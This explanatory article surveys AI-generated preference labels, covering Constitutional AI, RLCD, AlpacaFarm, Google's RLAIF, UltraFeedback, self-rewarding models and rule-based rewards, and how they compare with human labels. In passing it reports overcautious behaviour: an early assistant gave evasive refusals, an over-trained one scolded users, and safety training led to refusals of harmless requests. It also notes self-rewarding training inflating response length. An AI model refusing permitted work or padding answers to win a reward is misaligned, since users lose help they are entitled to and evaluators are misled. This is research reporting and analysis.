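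Fast sampling also matters more, because each prompt now needs a group of responses, and generating them is usually slow. Stability remains a research problem at larger scales. Lambert's references include several 2025 papers on new policy updates, one of which has "stable and efficient reinforcement learning for LLMs" in its title.

Tool use complicates training further. When a model searches the web, its transcript includes text from the search engine, and training must skip those tokens so that the model learns only from the ones it generated. GRPO also gives useful and pointless searches in the same transcript equal credit. To distinguish them, *CriticSearch* (2025) brought back a critic, which evaluates the individual steps after the search is over.

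## How did AI-generated preference labels appear in several places?

Reinforcement learning and direct objectives such as DPO both need judgments about which responses are better. Collecting these judgments from people is slow and costs money. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method in which a language model makes some of them, and at least eight more papers on model-made preference labels followed within two years. Some extended Anthropic's method, while others came from researchers who wanted cheaper experiments or had noticed that GPT-4 could judge chatbots.

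### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's April 2022 assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They wrote 16 principles for revising answers and another 16 for comparing them, and called these principles a constitution.

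The first stage starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it will give harmful advice if asked:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke it, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It receives a randomly chosen principle and criticises its own answer. Here it points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the fault.
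4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has made four revisions.

The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, adding ordinary helpful ones so that it stayed useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, reads the conversation, one principle and both answers, then chooses between them. Its label is the probability $p$ that it gives to answer A, and the reward model learns to match that probability:

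$$\mathcal{L}=-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

The loss for a label $p$ is lowest when the score gap equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.41 for a label of 60% and 4.6 for a label of 99%. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% gave better behaviour. The rest of the process is ordinary RLHF, which the paper renames reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

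People still supplied much of the data. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so 43% of its labels were human. The helpful model used in the first stage had also been trained on human comparisons, and people wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than an equally helpful one trained with human labels for harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. But the test favoured it, because the evaluators were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the other model was trained on comparisons collected before that instruction existed. Some of the gain may therefore come from better instructions rather than from AI labels. Training for too long made the assistant scold users or offer stock reassurance.

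Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores of the method's revisions. The written critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones, and they were often inaccurate.

### Labels without a judge

Two groups created preference labels without having a model judge the responses. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (May 2023), Kim, Bae and colleagues ranked responses by how they had been produced. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt usually writes a better answer. For each of 10,000 prompts, they collected answers from five LLaMA setups, ranging from a 30-billion-parameter model with carefully written examples down to a 7-billion-parameter model with one example, and ranked the answers in that order.

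The assumption often fails, so they discarded suspicious pairs, including many in which the supposed winner was unusually short. They also kept a pair only if a second reward model agreed with its order. That model was trained on Stack Exchange answers, so it reflected some human judgement from forum votes. The team trained a reward model on the remaining pairs, about 13,000, and used it to produce a chatbot called ALMoST, which people preferred to Alpaca 55% of the time.

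In July, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) introduced *RLCD*, which gives one model two prompts, one asking for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. The method labels the first response as preferred without checking it. They used different prompts because two answers to the same prompt are often too similar for a weak labeller to distinguish. In one example, both answers helped a user to smear somebody, yet the labeller gave one a 58% chance of being better.

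The RLCD paper compared RLCD with a reimplementation of RLAIF, Anthropic's method, because Anthropic had not released its code. People rated the results for harmlessness on a scale where the two methods' average scores add up to 9. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, RLCD scored 5.62 and RLAIF 3.38. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 4.71 and 4.29, so most of RLCD's advantage disappeared once the labeller was better.

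*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the "good" prompt does not guarantee the better answer, and adds a step in which the model scores both answers. This objection doesn't apply when a program can check the answer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of asking for a description of the ocean with and without an instruction to use only lower-case letters. A program can confirm which response obeys the instruction, so no person or model has to judge them.

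### Models as cheap annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, also from May 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues instead wanted to let academic groups rehearse RLHF experiments before paying for human labels. They built 13 simulated annotators from OpenAI's models, giving each different instructions and examples, and reversed 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers.

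The noise made the simulation more realistic. With human labels, training too hard against the reward model eventually made answers worse. The noisy annotators reproduced this decline, but a single GPT-4 annotator did not. The single annotator was better, however, for training a model for people to use. Before preference training, people preferred the model's answers to those of text-davinci-003 44% of the time. After PPO training, the figure was 55% with human labels, 50% with the single GPT-4 annotator's labels, and 43% with the noisy ones. The single annotator's labels therefore gave about half the benefit of human ones.

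Google's study of September 2023 found no such gap. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked the question that Anthropic's experiment had left open, whether AI labels work as well as human labels for the same task. Their labeller was the largest version of PaLM 2, Google's language model. It read instructions for the task and two responses, and in most of the better set-ups it explained its reasoning before choosing. The version of the paper published in 2024 reports these human judgements:

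| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in this table is statistically significant. In a separate test, people rated 88% of responses harmless after training with AI labels, 76% after training with human labels and 64% after SFT alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Adding AI labels to human ones did not improve on human labels alone.

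They also tried training without a reward model. A small version of PaLM 2 rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. On summaries, this beat SFT 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small model labelled pairs for a reward model. Calling a language model for every response takes more compute during training, but its ratings do not go out of date as the policy changes.

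In October, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) published *UltraFeedback*, the dataset that Zephyr and many later DPO experiments used. They collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, drawing on 17 models. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given a written description of each score and had to explain its ratings. The team wanted to give open developers preference data that they could not afford to collect from people.

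### Models that grade themselves

All these labellers stay fixed while the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used the policy as its own labeller, so that its labelling could improve too. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four responses to each prompt and scored them out of 5, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on its best and worst responses, and repeated the process with the new model.

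Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of self-grading and to 20.4% after two. Average response length also rose, from 1,092 to 2,552, and the team acknowledged that this may explain some of the gain. Performance on mathematics and reasoning improved little.

The model also became a better judge, mostly before it began grading itself. After ordinary fine-tuning, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Training on 1,630 example evaluations, selected because they matched human rankings, raised this to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-grading added only three percentage points. The wording of the grading instructions had an even larger effect, as using a different five-point scale reduced agreement from 65.1% to 26.6%.

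The method was less self-contained than its name implies, because the new prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which was trained on human comparisons. *ALMA* (2024) notes more generally that models used to produce synthetic data have usually learned from large, mostly undisclosed sets of labelled data.

In February 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a separate language model as the judge, but queried it throughout training. Their method is called online AI feedback. According to Winata and colleagues, the policy generates two responses at every step, the judge picks one, and the policy immediately trains on the pair with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. The method combines a simple loss with fresh samples and needs no reward model.

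*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version of self-rewarding in which the reward is the response's log-probability, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, so the model doesn't have to judge anything. Training then makes responses that were already likely even more likely. This can make the model's answers more consistent, but it can't teach the model preferences that it has never encountered.

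### Rules, rubrics and checklists

OpenAI's researchers thought that general principles left the labeller too much discretion. Vague instructions caused the same problem with human labellers. In one OpenAI experiment, some labellers favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users outside the US.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

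$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $r$ is a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The team fitted the weights $w_i$ to synthetic responses whose correct order followed from the rules. People labelled just 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine their questions to the grader. Sparrow had also used separate rules, but with far more human labelling.

On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. The difference came largely from fewer refusals of harmless requests. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the human safety data had lowered the overall score. The method needs a capable grader, since the largest model answered the questions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

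In July 2025 several groups extended this approach from safety to general quality. "Rubrics as Rewards", from Scale AI, gave each prompt its own list of criteria for a judge model to apply. "Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models" derived the list from the user's instruction. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 described a model that compared its own responses using written rubrics. Lambert explains that rubrics are attractive because they extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't verify. They also resemble the written standards in UltraFeedback and the five-point scale for self-grading. The three works look concurrent, since they came out too close together for copying to be likely.

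By 2026, the best AI judges had themselves become too expensive to use freely. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) treats Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert when training the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. Opus writes a detailed report and gives a score, but the paper describes training directly on its scores as impractical. Haiku, which is cheaper, therefore also grades the plans, guided by a limited number of Opus's reports.

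### How good are the labels?

| Source of the judgements | Human judgements used for comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, largest version | Summaries, confident choices only | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2, largest version | Helpful replies | 69.1% |
| PaLM 2, largest version | Harmless replies | 72.1% |
| AlpacaFarm's annotators | Majority of three crowdworkers | 65% |
| ALMoST's reward model | Anthropic's helpfulness data | 65.2% |
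| Reward model trained only on UltraFeedback | Four public datasets | 66.8% |
| Self-rewarding model, final round | OpenAssistant rankings | 81.7% |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In AlpacaFarm's test, a single crowdworker agreed with the majority 66% of the time, so the simulated annotators were about as good as one person. Google's 78% is less impressive than it looks because Lee's team measured it after removing the pairs on which the human labeller was unsure. They compared it with the 73–77% agreement among people on OpenAI's summaries, but people would probably have agreed more often on the remaining pairs too.

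Agreement also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a labeller makes. Different people's random errors partly cancel out, but one model can repeat the same error across many labels. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) lists avoiding human biases as one advantage of model-generated feedback, but the model may have learned those biases or have others of its own.

The clearest bias that human and AI labels share is a preference for long answers. Kim and colleagues report that always choosing the longer reply would match the human choice on 59.4% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm favoured longer replies. AI labels therefore did not introduce this bias, though repeated self-grading may amplify it. After a correction for length, Google's models still beat SFT on the main tasks, but on Stanford's Reddit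 preferences neither AI nor human labels produced a meaningful improvement.

A model may also favour its own style. AlpacaFarm's annotators, all built from OpenAI's models, chose GPT-4's answers over text-davinci-003's 79% of the time, compared with 70% for people. They chose ChatGPT's answers over text-davinci-003's 61% of the time, compared with 53% for people. But they were harsher than people on an older OpenAI model, so they were not simply favouring the company's models. Kim and colleagues also found that GPT-4 rated Vicuna, an imitation of ChatGPT, more highly than people did. A bias towards familiar style could explain this, but people could also have missed real differences in quality.

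Researchers have partial remedies. Google's team presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because small models in particular tended to favour one position. Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same family, so that a family's style would not be a reliable sign of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes work on correcting a large set of biased AI labels with a small set of good human ones.

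### Who got the idea from whom

| Work | Posted | Months after Constitutional AI | What decides the label or score | What the judge is told | Main route to the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMoST | May 2023 | 5 | Model size and prompt | No judge | Anthropic's 2021 work |
| AlpacaFarm | May 2023 | 5 | 13 annotators built from OpenAI models | Guidelines and examples | Cheaper experiments, AI evaluation |
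| RLCD | July 2023 | 7 | Which prompt produced the response | No judge | Constitutional AI |
| Google's RLAIF | September 2023 | 9 | PaLM 2 | Instructions for the task | Constitutional AI |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 10 | GPT-4 | Standards for four qualities | Earlier AI feedback, lack of open data |
| Self-rewarding models | January 2024 | 13 | The policy itself | A five-point scale | AI evaluation, repeated DPO |
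| Online AI feedback | February 2024 | 14 | A separate language model | To pick the better response | RLAIF and DPO |
| Rule-based rewards | July 2024 | 19 | A helpful-only model | Yes-or-no questions | Sparrow and Constitutional AI |

RLCD and Google's study derive from Constitutional AI. Yang's team modelled RLCD's 16 pairs of prompts on Anthropic's principles, and Lee's team at Google credited Anthropic with introducing RLAIF. Two of Lee's co-authors, Thomas Mesnard and Johan Ferret, then worked on online AI feedback.

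ALMoST and AlpacaFarm are harder to classify. Both papers cite Constitutional AI, so both groups knew of it by the time of publication. But for ALMoST, Kim's team took its ranking rule from Askell's 2021 paper and mentioned Constitutional AI only when discussing another system. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois's team stressed that it aimed to imitate human annotators, including their mistakes, and connected its work with the growing use of models to evaluate chatbots. The two teams reached AI labels by separate routes, but they did not invent them independently. ALMoST and RLCD are probably concurrent, since they appeared two months apart and RLCD's review of related work does not mention ALMoST.

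The best candidate for independent invention comes from research outside chatbots. Minae Kwon, Dorsa Sadigh and two colleagues gave GPT-3 a description of what a user wanted and used its answers to reward a reinforcement learning agent. They published at the ICLR 2023 conference, which had closed submissions in September 2022, three months before Constitutional AI appeared.

Publication dates are an even poorer guide to when companies put the idea into products. Anthropic said in May 2023 that it used Constitutional AI to train its chatbot Claude. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI had already described a form of rule-based reward, in which GPT-4 used a written rubric to reward correct refusals. That was three months after Anthropic's paper, but OpenAI did not publish a detailed account until July 2024, about 19 months after the paper.

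The share of AI labels in the training data of today's commercial models is even harder to establish. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned from general text. Companies keep these processes private, so outsiders can't check whether a model reflects the instructions its labellers received.
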